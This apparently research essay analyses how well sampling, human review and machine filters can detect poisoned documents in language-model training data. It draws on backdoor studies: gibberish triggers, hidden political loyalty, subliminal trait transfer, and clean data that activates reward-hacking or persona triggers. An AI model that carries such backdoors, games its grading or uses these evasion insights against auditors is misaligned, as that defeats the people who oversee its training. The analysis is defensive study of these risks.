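The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, at least 95% of samples of this size would contain a poison. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.3%, which would also depend on how likely poisoning was in the first place.

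Researchers can use the formula before a survey as well as after it. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* describes tests on 1,248 stored samples from animals in Thailand. If 0.5% of the animals carried the virus, the chance of at least one positive sample would be 99.8%, but at 0.1% it would fall to 71%. If no samples were positive, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the share of animals carrying the virus at 0.24%.

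*SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that checks a sample to estimate how many records in a collection match a description. When no record in the sample matches, the service estimates zero but also reports an upper limit. It uses a 90% version of the rule, 2.3/n, and never sets the limit below 1%, however large the sample. For Dolma 3's final mix, 1% would be 39 million documents.

According to *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a single positive test doesn't show that prevalence is above the level the survey was designed to detect. Likewise, one poison in a sample of 1,000 would be weak evidence about whether there are thousands or millions more.

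### How far a clean sample should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' theorem shows how much a clean sample should change an auditor's belief. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability q that someone has planted k poisons, and otherwise expects none. If a sample would detect the poisons with probability P, then after a clean sample the probability of poisoning falls to

q(1 − P) / (1 − qP).

If q is 10% and the possible attack is 250 poisons in a billion documents, the auditor should still put the probability of poisoning at 9.998% after 1,000 clean documents, 8.0% after a million, and about 0.5% after 12 million. If the suspected attack instead needed 0.1% of all documents, 3,000 clean ones would lower the probability to 0.5%. A clean sample of a few thousand documents is therefore good evidence against a large attack but barely changes the probability of a small one.

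Veterinary epidemiologists use the term "probability of freedom from infection" for the probability that there is no infection given a negative survey. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* treats this as a separate standard from the survey's chance of detecting an infection. An auditor who reports only that a sample was clean has given neither the probability that the dataset is free of poison nor the sample's chance of detecting it.

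The calculation depends on the starting belief, and there is no neutral choice. A common choice is to treat every possible poison rate as equally likely before the audit. After 1,000 clean documents, this gives an expected rate of about 0.1%, or 3.9 million poisons in Dolma 3's final mix. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" starting belief, gives half as many. Neither number is good evidence about real attackers. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting results and argues for using whatever information is available. For a corpus, that includes the experiments showing that a few hundred poisons can be enough for an attack to work, which is a reason to take very low rates seriously.

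### Why reading adaptively doesn't help

If k poisons are in random places among N documents and nothing distinguishes them before inspection, no scheme that reads n documents can find a poison with probability above nk/N. This limit holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on the ones already read.

To prove this, imagine a clean corpus with N numbered places, and then replace the documents in k randomly chosen places with poisons.

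1. Take any scheme for choosing what to read next. If it involves coin tosses, fix their results in advance. On the clean corpus, the scheme would read some set of n places, S. Since no poisons are involved yet, S doesn't depend on where the poisons will go.

2. On the poisoned corpus, the scheme reads the same documents in the same order until it reaches its first poison, because up to then it has seen exactly the same text. It therefore finds a poison only if one of the places in S contains one.

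3. Each place in S contains a poison with probability k/N. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the chance that S contains a poison is at most nk/N. This holds for every possible result of the coin tosses, so it also holds on average.

If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisons, a random sample of a million documents has at most a 25% chance of containing at least one. That limit is the sum of each poison's chance of being sampled, which counts samples with two or more poisons more than once, so the actual probability is lower, at 22%.

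The proof also gives the stronger result that every scheme that reads n different documents does equally well. S is a set of n positions and the poisons are in random positions, so the chance that S contains a poison is exactly the P of the original formula. Reading the first n documents would therefore be as good as reading a random sample.

Drawing at random is still useful because real attackers don't place their poisons at random. An attacker who knew that auditors always read the first million documents could put the poisons elsewhere. A random draw gives the same detection probability wherever the poisons are, provided the attacker can't predict which documents will be drawn.

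*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a similar theorem about testing models for harmful outputs. If harm is rarer than a boundary that depends on how many trials the testers can run, finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem covers roughly independent trials. How much testers gain by adapting their prompts to the model's answers is still an open question, since one answer may well help them find a harmful one. When poisons are placed randomly in a corpus, reading the clean documents doesn't help locate them.

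An auditor can do better than this limit only by using information gathered before reading. Suppose an auditor has good reason to think that all 250 poisons in a billion documents come from a particular 1% of the corpus. If that is right, one in 40,000 of those 10 million documents is poisoned, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires reading 120,000 documents instead of 12 million. One person could read them in a year. If the poisons are all elsewhere, the chance of finding one is zero. Auditors who are less sure can sample suspect sources more heavily while still sampling the rest.

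### Finding one poison is much easier than removing enough

Finding a single poison does very little to stop the attack. A random sample of 12 million documents from a billion would contain three of the 250 poisons on average. Removing them would leave 247, which is probably still enough for the attack to work.

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, so an auditor would have to remove 150 of the 250, or 60%. Reading a random share of the corpus finds the same share of the poisons on average, so the auditor would have to read about 60% of the corpus. For a billion documents, that is 600 million, or 5,000 years of full-time work for one person at a minute per document. Because the number of poisons found varies from sample to sample, reading 60% gives only about a 50% chance of finding at least 150. A 95% chance requires reading about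 65%.

The auditor would have to read less if the attack stopped working well before the number of poisons fell to 100. If it needed 200 poisons, removing 51 would stop it, but finding those 51 would still mean reading about a fifth of the corpus. The auditor normally doesn't know how many poisons the attack needs or how many were planted. If the attacker had planted 500, getting down to 100 would mean reading 80% of the corpus.

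Removing every poison is even harder. An auditor who inspected a random 99% of the corpus would have an 8% chance of catching all 250 poisoned documents.

Finding one poison is therefore useful mainly as a clue to the others. Once the auditor knows what it looks like or where it came from, they can tell the remaining poisons apart from other documents, and the limit on blind reading no longer applies. An attacker can weaken this advantage by making the poisons differ from each other.

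### A sample audit that worked

Lamerton and Roger carried out an audit of this kind on the fine-tuning data for their model with a hidden political loyalty. They drew 100 random transcripts from each data mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate each one from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. Then they checked how many of the transcripts with the highest rating were poisoned:

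| Poison rate | Average number of poisons in 100 transcripts | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6.3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3.1 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring the data can serve as a primary line of defence, since one flagged transcript is enough to start an investigation. This is reasonable at the rates they tested. At the lowest, 3.125%, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing a poison, but this is almost exactly the lowest rate at which a sample of that size is reliable.

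If one in 10,000 transcripts were poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain a poison only about 1% of the time. In the other 99% of audits, even a skilled model would have nothing to find. It would have to rate about 32,000 transcripts to restore the 96% chance. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, a sample of 100 would include one about once in 40,000 attempts.

In each of the three samples, two harmless transcripts received the highest rating. A person can easily check two or three top-rated transcripts, and at a 3.125% poisoning rate, one of the three is a real poison. If false alarms were equally frequent in a sample of 32,000, a person would have to check about 640 harmless transcripts for an average of three poisons.

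The samples are small, and Lamerton and Roger caution that attackers may craft training data that such a monitor wouldn't detect. But their experiment suggests that random samples can work well when poison makes up a few percent of a dataset, as it might in a small fine-tuning set. At the lower rates expected in pretraining, random samples fail even if the monitor is perfect.

### Surveys for mad cow disease

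The same arithmetic applied when veterinary services had to show that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) was rare. In 2006 the United States had about 42 million adult cattle and had found two infected native animals in its recent testing. The US Department of Agriculture's animal health agency wanted to be able to detect one case per million, or 42 infected animals nationwide.

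APHIS's *Sample Size Estimate for BSE Ongoing Surveillance* (2006) gives three calculations of how many randomly chosen cattle must be tested to detect BSE at a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence: 3,000,000, 2,995,730 and 2,891,389. These match the formulas above. The first is 3/rate, and the second replaces 3 with the more precise 2.996. The third is slightly lower because it accounts for the sample being about 7% of the herd. A poison rate of 250 in a billion documents is a quarter of the BSE rate, so detecting it takes four times as many samples.

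The agency concentrated on cattle that were more likely to be infected instead of testing three million at random. These included animals with suspicious symptoms, those that had died on the farm and those sent for slaughter after an injury or illness. A statistical model gave each test points, with one point equal in value to one random sample. Over seven years the agency had tested 735,213 animals, with an average of 9.5 points each. At that average, about 45,000 tests a year could replace 429,000 random ones. The agency settled on 40,000 a year, with more emphasis on the groups that scored highest.

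A points system depends on accurate weights and labels. In the international version, a cow between four and seven years old scored 750 points as a clinical suspect but 0.2 if it came from routine slaughter. *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that some countries claimed more clinical suspects than seemed justified in order to collect points. In 2023 the World Organisation for Animal Health replaced the system with one that has no numerical targets and concentrates on animals with symptoms.

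That approach depends on people noticing the symptoms. Nielsen and colleagues report that none of the cases found in the EU in the previous ten years had been reported as a clinical suspect. They considered 55 cases from the EU and the UK and agreed that the new rules would have selected only three for testing, but disagreed about another 24. The EU had found its cases because it also tested cattle without suspicious symptoms, especially animals that had died on farms.

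Corpus auditors are worse off than cattle inspectors for two reasons. First, an attacker can evade inspection by choosing sources and wording that look harmless, which BSE can't do. Second, a disease survey has to set a design prevalence, the minimum level the infection would reach if it were present. This is often reasonable for a contagious disease, because an infection that gets in will usually spread. Poisoned documents don't multiply on their own, so their minimum is whatever number an attacker thinks is enough.

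### When the audited party might steer the draw

All these calculations assume an honest draw. That may be a poor assumption if a company selling a dataset, or a developer answering to a regulator, chooses which documents to show. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, propose a protocol called NoCherry that lets outsiders check the draw without seeing the whole dataset. It works as follows:

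1. The data holder computes a hash of every item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item, and registers the full list with several independent servers. Random values mixed into the fingerprints stop outsiders from guessing the contents.

2. A public randomness beacon, run jointly by many organisations, produces a new random value every three seconds. A value that doesn't exist yet when the holder registers the list determines which items are in the sample.

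3. The holder reveals those items. Anyone can check that they match the registered fingerprints and that the random value really selected them. If the holder withholds a selected item, the audit fails.

The holder could still cheat by registering several versions of the list and publishing only the most favourable draw. Suppose ten of the list's 1,000 items are bad and the audit reveals 10% of the list. The holder has a 35% chance of escaping detection with one draw, and an 88% chance with five secret attempts. NoCherry prevents this by having the auditor agree a name for the audit in advance and requiring the servers to accept only one list under that name. The auditor also asks the servers directly what the holder registered, so the holder can't abandon an unfavourable draw and try again.

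The protocol seems practical for large collections. A registered list takes about 67 bytes per item, so a list for Dolma 3's final mix would need about 260 gigabytes. However, the researchers tested lists of only up to 100,000 items and regard list size as the main obstacle to scaling.

Verifying that a sample was drawn honestly does not raise the chance that an honest sample contains a poison. Karamuk and colleagues use the same detection formula and call random audits "weak against a handful of bad items". If an audit reveals 10% of a dataset, it will include at least one of 50 bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. A 10% sample would almost certainly include some of 250 poisons, but 10% of Dolma 3's final mix is 387 million documents. An honest sample of 1,000 documents would miss all 250 poisons 99.99% of the time, so a supplier who knew about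 them would have little reason to rig the draw.

The threat of a large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but only to a point. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if an audit has a 10% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty must be at least nine times what the cheat stands to gain. For the sample of 1,000 from Dolma 3, it would have to be more than 15,000 times the gain. Punishment also requires identifying the attacker, which may be impossible if they placed the poison anonymously on a public website.

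Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, reach a similar conclusion about a different kind of audit. Their system lets a customer recompute randomly chosen blocks of the training process to check whether a cloud company fine-tuned a model as agreed. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten would reveal the tampering about 65% of the time. Because the company has to commit to its records before it learns which blocks the customer will check, its best strategy is to tamper with as few blocks as possible, just as a poisoner does best with the smallest number of documents that works.

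NoCherry's guarantee also covers only the items that the holder registers. A supplier could leave poisoned documents off the list and add them to the training data later, and every sample drawn from the list would still be random and free of poison. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the developer trained on the registered documents and nothing else.

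## Whether a reader recognises a poison

All the probabilities so far hold only if the reader recognises every poison. Real readers miss some, and even an expert cannot tell certain poisons from clean text. Sensitivity, s, is the share of examined poisons that the reader flags.

### How sensitivity changes the sample size

Each randomly drawn document is a poison with probability k/N, and the reader flags a poison with probability s, so each draw leads to a detection with probability s × k/N. Low sensitivity therefore has the same effect as a lower poison rate. The detection probability becomes

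P ≈ 1 − exp(−snk/N),

and a 95% chance of detection requires

n ≈ 3/(s × rate).

At s = 0.1, the sample must be ten times as large as for a perfect reader. At s = 0, even the whole corpus is not a large enough sample. The table applies this to 250 poisons in a billion documents. Its last column is 1 − (1 − s)^k, the chance that someone who read every document would flag at least one of the k poisons.

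| Sensitivity | Documents needed for a 95% chance | Chance of detection after reading the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 100% |
| 0.5 | 24 million | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 120 million | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | more than the corpus contains | 92% |
| 0.001 | more than the corpus contains | 22% |
| 0 | no number is enough | 0% |

Low sensitivity also makes a clean sample less informative. For a perfect reader, 12 million clean documents lower the probability of poisoning from 10% to about 0.5%. For a reader with a sensitivity of 0.1, the same sample lowers it only to 7.6%.

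The formulas also assume that missing one poison doesn't make the reader more likely to miss the next. This is optimistic, because an attacker will often make all the poisons in the same way. Suppose the reader has a 10% chance of knowing enough to see what is wrong with this kind of document, and otherwise misses every one. The average sensitivity is still 0.1, but no sample can raise the detection probability above 10%. A second reader with different expertise would then help more than a bigger sample. Readers do differ, as the two who checked HPLT's Czech pages showed.

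### Tests with human readers

Studies of how well people spot poisoned text are small. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes a test in which 34 students tried to pick out the one text in each set of five that contained a trigger. When the trigger was an unnatural sentence, 97% of them chose correctly. For two backdoors triggered by a text's topic rather than its wording, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. Because the results varied so much with the type of trigger, a single figure for "human sensitivity" would mean very little.

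Expertise doesn't always help a reader recognise poison. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience reviewed training data for a code model. They easily found two cruder kinds of poisoned code but could not tell a third kind from normal code. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports a similar result for ordinary text. Three people sorted 40 poisoned and 160 clean samples into human-written and machine-written. Of the three kinds of poison tested, they had the most trouble with the one whose labels were correct.

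These results probably overstate how well an auditor would do. In the first and last of these tests, the students knew that exactly one text in each set of five was poisoned. An auditor looking for 250 poisoned documents among a billion would read four million documents, on average, for each poisoned one, and could not rely on picking the oddest of five.

### Poisons that look like gibberish

The poisons in Souly and colleagues' main experiment are among the easiest to recognise because they contain gibberish. The best-known figure in this field, 250 documents, therefore comes from poisons that almost any reader would find odd.

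A reader may find a poisoned page odd without recognising it as an attack. Web corpora are full of unnatural-looking text, and someone who has already seen hundreds of broken pages may dismiss a poison as one more. Removing it as junk does no harm, but it gives nobody a reason to look for the other 249 poisoned documents.

A poison can also look like nonsense without revealing what it trains a model to do. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. The method is meant to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained a model on it. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The largest model predicted the secret responses so well that a model that hadn't seen the poisons would have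 had about a 1 in 10^55 chance of doing the same. Its scores on standard tests did not change significantly.

Even an auditor who knew the secret prompt and response would find neither by searching this corpus, but the poisons still look abnormal. They are jumbles of unrelated words and fragments, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that their poisons are not stealthy enough to escape detection. The usefulness of such a classifier on a whole corpus also depends on how many clean pages it marks as low quality.

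### Poisons that read normally

A fluent document that states a false rule is harder to recognise. *Out-of-context and out-of-scope* discusses how inserting descriptions of a behaviour into a model's training data can affect what the model does. It compares this to laboratory experiments in which a drink's brand name, shown too briefly for thirsty people to notice, influenced which drink they chose. A reader of the training data has an advantage over those people, because the rule is written in the text. Some of the poisons in Hu, Hu and colleagues' agent experiments likewise stated their rule in ordinary prose.

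It is hard to know that the rule is false and that someone planted it. A reader may spot a false statement about a famous event, but probably not one about an obscure piece of software. Even a reader who spots a false statement may not be able to tell from the text alone whether it is an attack or an honest mistake, since honest mistakes are common on the web.

Other documents are harmless individually, and the harm comes from what a model infers from many of them together. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained a model on benevolent goals like those of the good Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. It had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour instead of memorising them.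 A reader checking the training examples would have found only benevolent goals.

### Signals outside the meaning of the text

Some data changes a model through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

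Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the teacher was misaligned (it tended to give harmful or hostile answers), about 10% of the student's answers were misaligned too, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The researchers also looked for hidden references to the traits. They read the most frequent outputs, asked a language model to judge the data, and put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them. None of these methods reliably found a trait, and a model asked to classify the data did no better than chance, so a reader's sensitivity on these lists is effectively zero.

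It's less clear that this threatens a pretraining corpus. The effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, and an outsider will not normally have a match for a model that doesn't exist yet. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a related attack on fine-tuning data that worked across different models and survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

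A dataset may reveal the trait even if no single document in it does. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make an entire set of number lists most probable, then had the model put it into words. The result named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that saw examples from the data and proposed instructions over many rounds never named it in 20 runs. The search also worked when the student had failed to pick up the trait, so the data contained a trace of the trait even when training did not pass it on.

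The method is promising for a fine-tuning set from one suspect source. It's much less promising for a web corpus, because a single recovered instruction may reflect only a dataset's most noticeable effects. A few hundred poisons among billions of documents would probably not influence that instruction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests examining gradients, the changes to the weights that the data would cause, because some properties of training data may not be visible in a model's internal activity.

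Madl (2026) warns in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* that an audit suited to one kind of hidden trait can give false assurance about another. A preference for one name raised that name's probability in the trained model, and a later scan could detect the increase. None of the four audits Madl tried detected a tendency to agree with users.

### When clean data makes a poison work

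Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that had little effect until they mixed it with clean data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on sets of 970 examples. The poisoned examples showed reward hacking, in which the assistant games the grading of a small task instead of doing it properly. Each came with a trigger, an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

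The researchers then asked unrelated questions and had a language model judge the answers. With the trigger, 4.3% of the untrained model's answers were misaligned. Training on poisoned examples alone raised this only to 6.7%, but training on a mixture with 20% poisoned examples raised it to 15.7%. Without the trigger, the rate for the mixture was 4.5%. The researchers took each run's highest rate during training, so the increase at the end of training may be smaller.

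The same pattern appeared in three other experiments, with larger differences:

| What the trigger sets off | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misreading a handwritten digit as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the German experiment, a model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. A student model trained on the combined set answered most questions from "Michael" in German and never did so for anyone else. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German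 in at most 4% of answers. When the researchers removed the names from the examples, the effect disappeared.

The poisons for the 19th-century persona were real but obsolete names of American birds, taken from an 1838 book and again given to Michael. The clean examples were names from the same book that are still in use. A reader would be very unlikely to flag an old name for a hawk as an attack.

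Clean data raised misalignment only when it resembled the poison. In the reward-hacking experiment, adding a common set of general instructions raised misalignment to 9.7%, while adding mathematics problems left it at 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone.

To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use ridge regression, a way of fitting a weighted sum of features that penalises large weights. Their model has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael):

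1. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which one goes with the trait, such as speaking German.

2. The task affects the whole format of an example, while the trigger is only a name. A small weight on the task is enough to account for the trait, so the penalty favours the task.

3. An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but not the task, so the trait hardly appears.

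4. Clean examples contain the task without the trait. They rule out the task as the explanation and leave the trigger.

The share of the trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger in conversation is then

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean ones match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty resists putting weight on the task and the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 3%.

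The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it does not predict that Gemma, another small model, learned the German behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

In the experiments, the same 5,000 lists are harmless in one training set and produce a backdoor in another. Whether a document is poisonous can therefore depend on the rest of the dataset, and inspecting those lists alone can't establish whether they are dangerous. Training a test model on a suspicious subset isn't a reliable check either, because it leaves out the clean data that makes the poison work. If an attack needs contrasting clean examples, the number of poisons doesn't fully describe its requirements.

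An auditor could still notice a problem in some of these cases. The reward-hacking examples openly show an assistant gaming a test, though not the wider misalignment that results. The researchers also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from different sources, but they haven't tested this.

Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs in pretraining. It may be weaker there. In the German experiment, adding still more clean data reduced the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-scale corpus, nearly every batch would contain none.

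### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that no method can recognise every backdoor by examining the data. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in an image classifier's training set and left the labels correct. The trained classifier then tended to label other things wearing hats as cats. But pictures of cats in hats are plausible, and a classifier could learn the same association from unaltered photographs.

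Some triggers arise without an attacker. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so many pictures of tennis balls look alike that adding a ball to another picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data, including language models, have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. In text, for example, "Once upon a time" makes a model likely to continue with a fairy tale. Without some idea of what clean data should contain, a detector has no basis for accepting this pattern and rejecting one that an attacker planted.

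Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack, and that attackers can evade a defence by violating its assumptions. Some defences assume that poisons look different from clean data inside the network, others that the trigger is small or that poisons reduce the model's accuracy on clean data. The hat is not a small trigger, and correctly labelled poisons need not reduce accuracy on clean data.

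This rules out a universal detector, but many real attacks leave traces that a detector could find by making a reasonable assumption. For the gibberish poisons, it is fairly safe to assume that ordinary pages don't turn into random characters after a strange string. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a broader assumption, based on the fact that a backdoor has to work. If a few poisons change the model's behaviour dramatically, the trigger should be the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which adding another example changes the model's answers most.

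They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in eight settings with 1.5% to 10% of the pictures poisoned. Their method ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one 74% to 96% of the time. They then removed the highest-ranked pictures, usually a tenth of the data, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on pictures with the trigger was then within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean pictures.

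However, they trained 100,000 models for each setting to estimate the strength of the features, and training that many large language models isn't feasible. Their assumption can also fail when poison is plentiful. In one setting, the models learned the backdoor so thoroughly from half the data that adding more poisons made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. The researchers had to train on smaller subsets before the trigger stood out. In a web corpus, the opposite problem seems more likely. Many legitimate patterns also appear in only a few hundred documents, and some of them may affect a model as strongly as a backdoor does.

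## Scanning every document by machine

A good objection to sampling is that software can scan every document in a corpus, so no poisoned document is left out by chance. Filter errors are a bigger problem for this approach than cost. In a corpus of a billion documents, even a very small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are poisoned documents.

### What a full scan costs

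A language model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to read one token, so reading D tokens takes about 2PD operations. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used this formula to calculate how much computation a large filter needs. They also measured the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 558 trillion operations per second while it trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

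The table combines the two figures for a trillion tokens, or about 650 million documents of Dolma 3's average length. It assumes that an H100 costs $3 per hour to rent.

| Reader | Parameters | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 400 million | 400 | $1,200 |
| Small language model | 7 billion | 7,000 | $21,000 |
| Large language model | 70 billion | 70,000 | $210,000 |

These are minimum figures, because real scans rarely use the chips at full capacity and a language model also has to generate a verdict. At $1 per million tokens, a commercial service would charge $1 million to scan a trillion tokens. Dolma 3's final mix has nearly six trillion tokens, so scanning it would cost about six times as much in each case.

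Developers with enough computing power to train on a corpus can usually scan all of it too. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes at least 6PD operations, three times as many as running the same model over the tokens without training. A filter as large as the model would therefore add about a third to the computation, and a filter a tenth of that size would add about 3%.

### A filter for biothreat knowledge

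O'Brien and colleagues wanted to build open models that lack knowledge useful for biological weapons, so that nobody could bring it out by modifying the model after release. They removed documents on the subject before training. Their filter works in stages, so that the more expensive reader sees only a small part of the corpus:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, which left a blocklist of 6,178.

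2. Software searched each of the 410 million pretraining documents for these terms. Any document with fewer than two passed without further checks, and 91.6% of them did.

3. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, read the remaining 8.4%, or about 35 million documents. The researchers had trained it on 198,000 labelled examples. It gave each part of a long document its own score.

4. If any part scored above a chosen threshold, the filter removed the whole document.

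In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught. Both versions lowered the models' scores on questions about the subject without a clear loss of general knowledge.

Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% as many operations as training the model. Only about 30% of those operations went into scanning, while half went into generating examples to train the classifier.

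The filter's overhead was larger when measured in time. The run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train one model. The keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors, presumably accounts for some of the extra time. At the same pace, scanning a trillion tokens would cost about $16,000, more than ten times the table's figure for a small classifier. A developer could still afford that easily, and one scan can serve many models.

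A filter for poison would be harder to build, because the developer usually doesn't know the trigger, the behaviour or the subject of the poisoned documents. O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove, had thousands of examples of it, and could rely on its distinctive vocabulary.

### Why most alarms are false

On test collections in which over a third of the documents were targets, the blocklist flagged 98% of the targets. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were targets, was between 44% and 58%. Precision falls as targets become rarer, so it would be lower for poisoned documents, which are much rarer than the targets in these tests.

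Suppose a corpus has N documents, k of them poisoned. A filter with sensitivity s flags about sk poisons. If its false-positive rate is f, it also flags about f(N − k) clean documents, so

precision = sk / (sk + f(N − k)).

A filter with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would be good by the standards of most classifiers. If it scanned a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Its precision would be about 0.02%, or one poisoned document in every 4,400 flagged.

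This argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty would soon ignore the alarms.

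Sensitivity matters much less for this purpose. In Axelsson's example, lowering it from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. Similarly, if attacks need a fixed number of poisoned documents, those documents become rarer as the corpus grows. At 250 in a billion, they are already 80 times rarer than the intrusions in Axelsson's example.

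### Raising an alarm

A developer can't tell from the number of documents a filter flags whether anyone has attacked the corpus. In the example, an attack raises that number from about 1,000,000 to 1,000,225, but chance alone can easily move it by 1,000 in either direction. Someone has to read the flagged documents, and at a minute each, a million of them would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

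However, the reader doesn't need to read every flagged document. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, poisons are 900 times as common in a random sample of the flagged documents as in a random sample of the corpus. The table shows how many flagged documents a perfect reader would have to sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisons. Without a filter, the number is 12 million.

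| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Precision | Flagged documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 0.002% | 133,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.02% | 13,300 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.2% | 1,330 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2% | 135 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 18% | 15 |

One person could read 13,300 flagged documents in about 220 hours, so even a filter with very poor precision can make an audit practical. But the reader must still recognise a poisoned document after thousands of false alarms. Those false alarms will often be the strangest clean documents in the corpus, so a poisoned one is harder to notice among them than among ordinary pages. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one in 4.4 million clean documents.

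### Discarding whatever the filter flags

Precision matters much less if the developer discards every flagged document without investigating. In the same example, this removes 0.1% of the clean data and leaves about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few for their gibberish backdoor to work.

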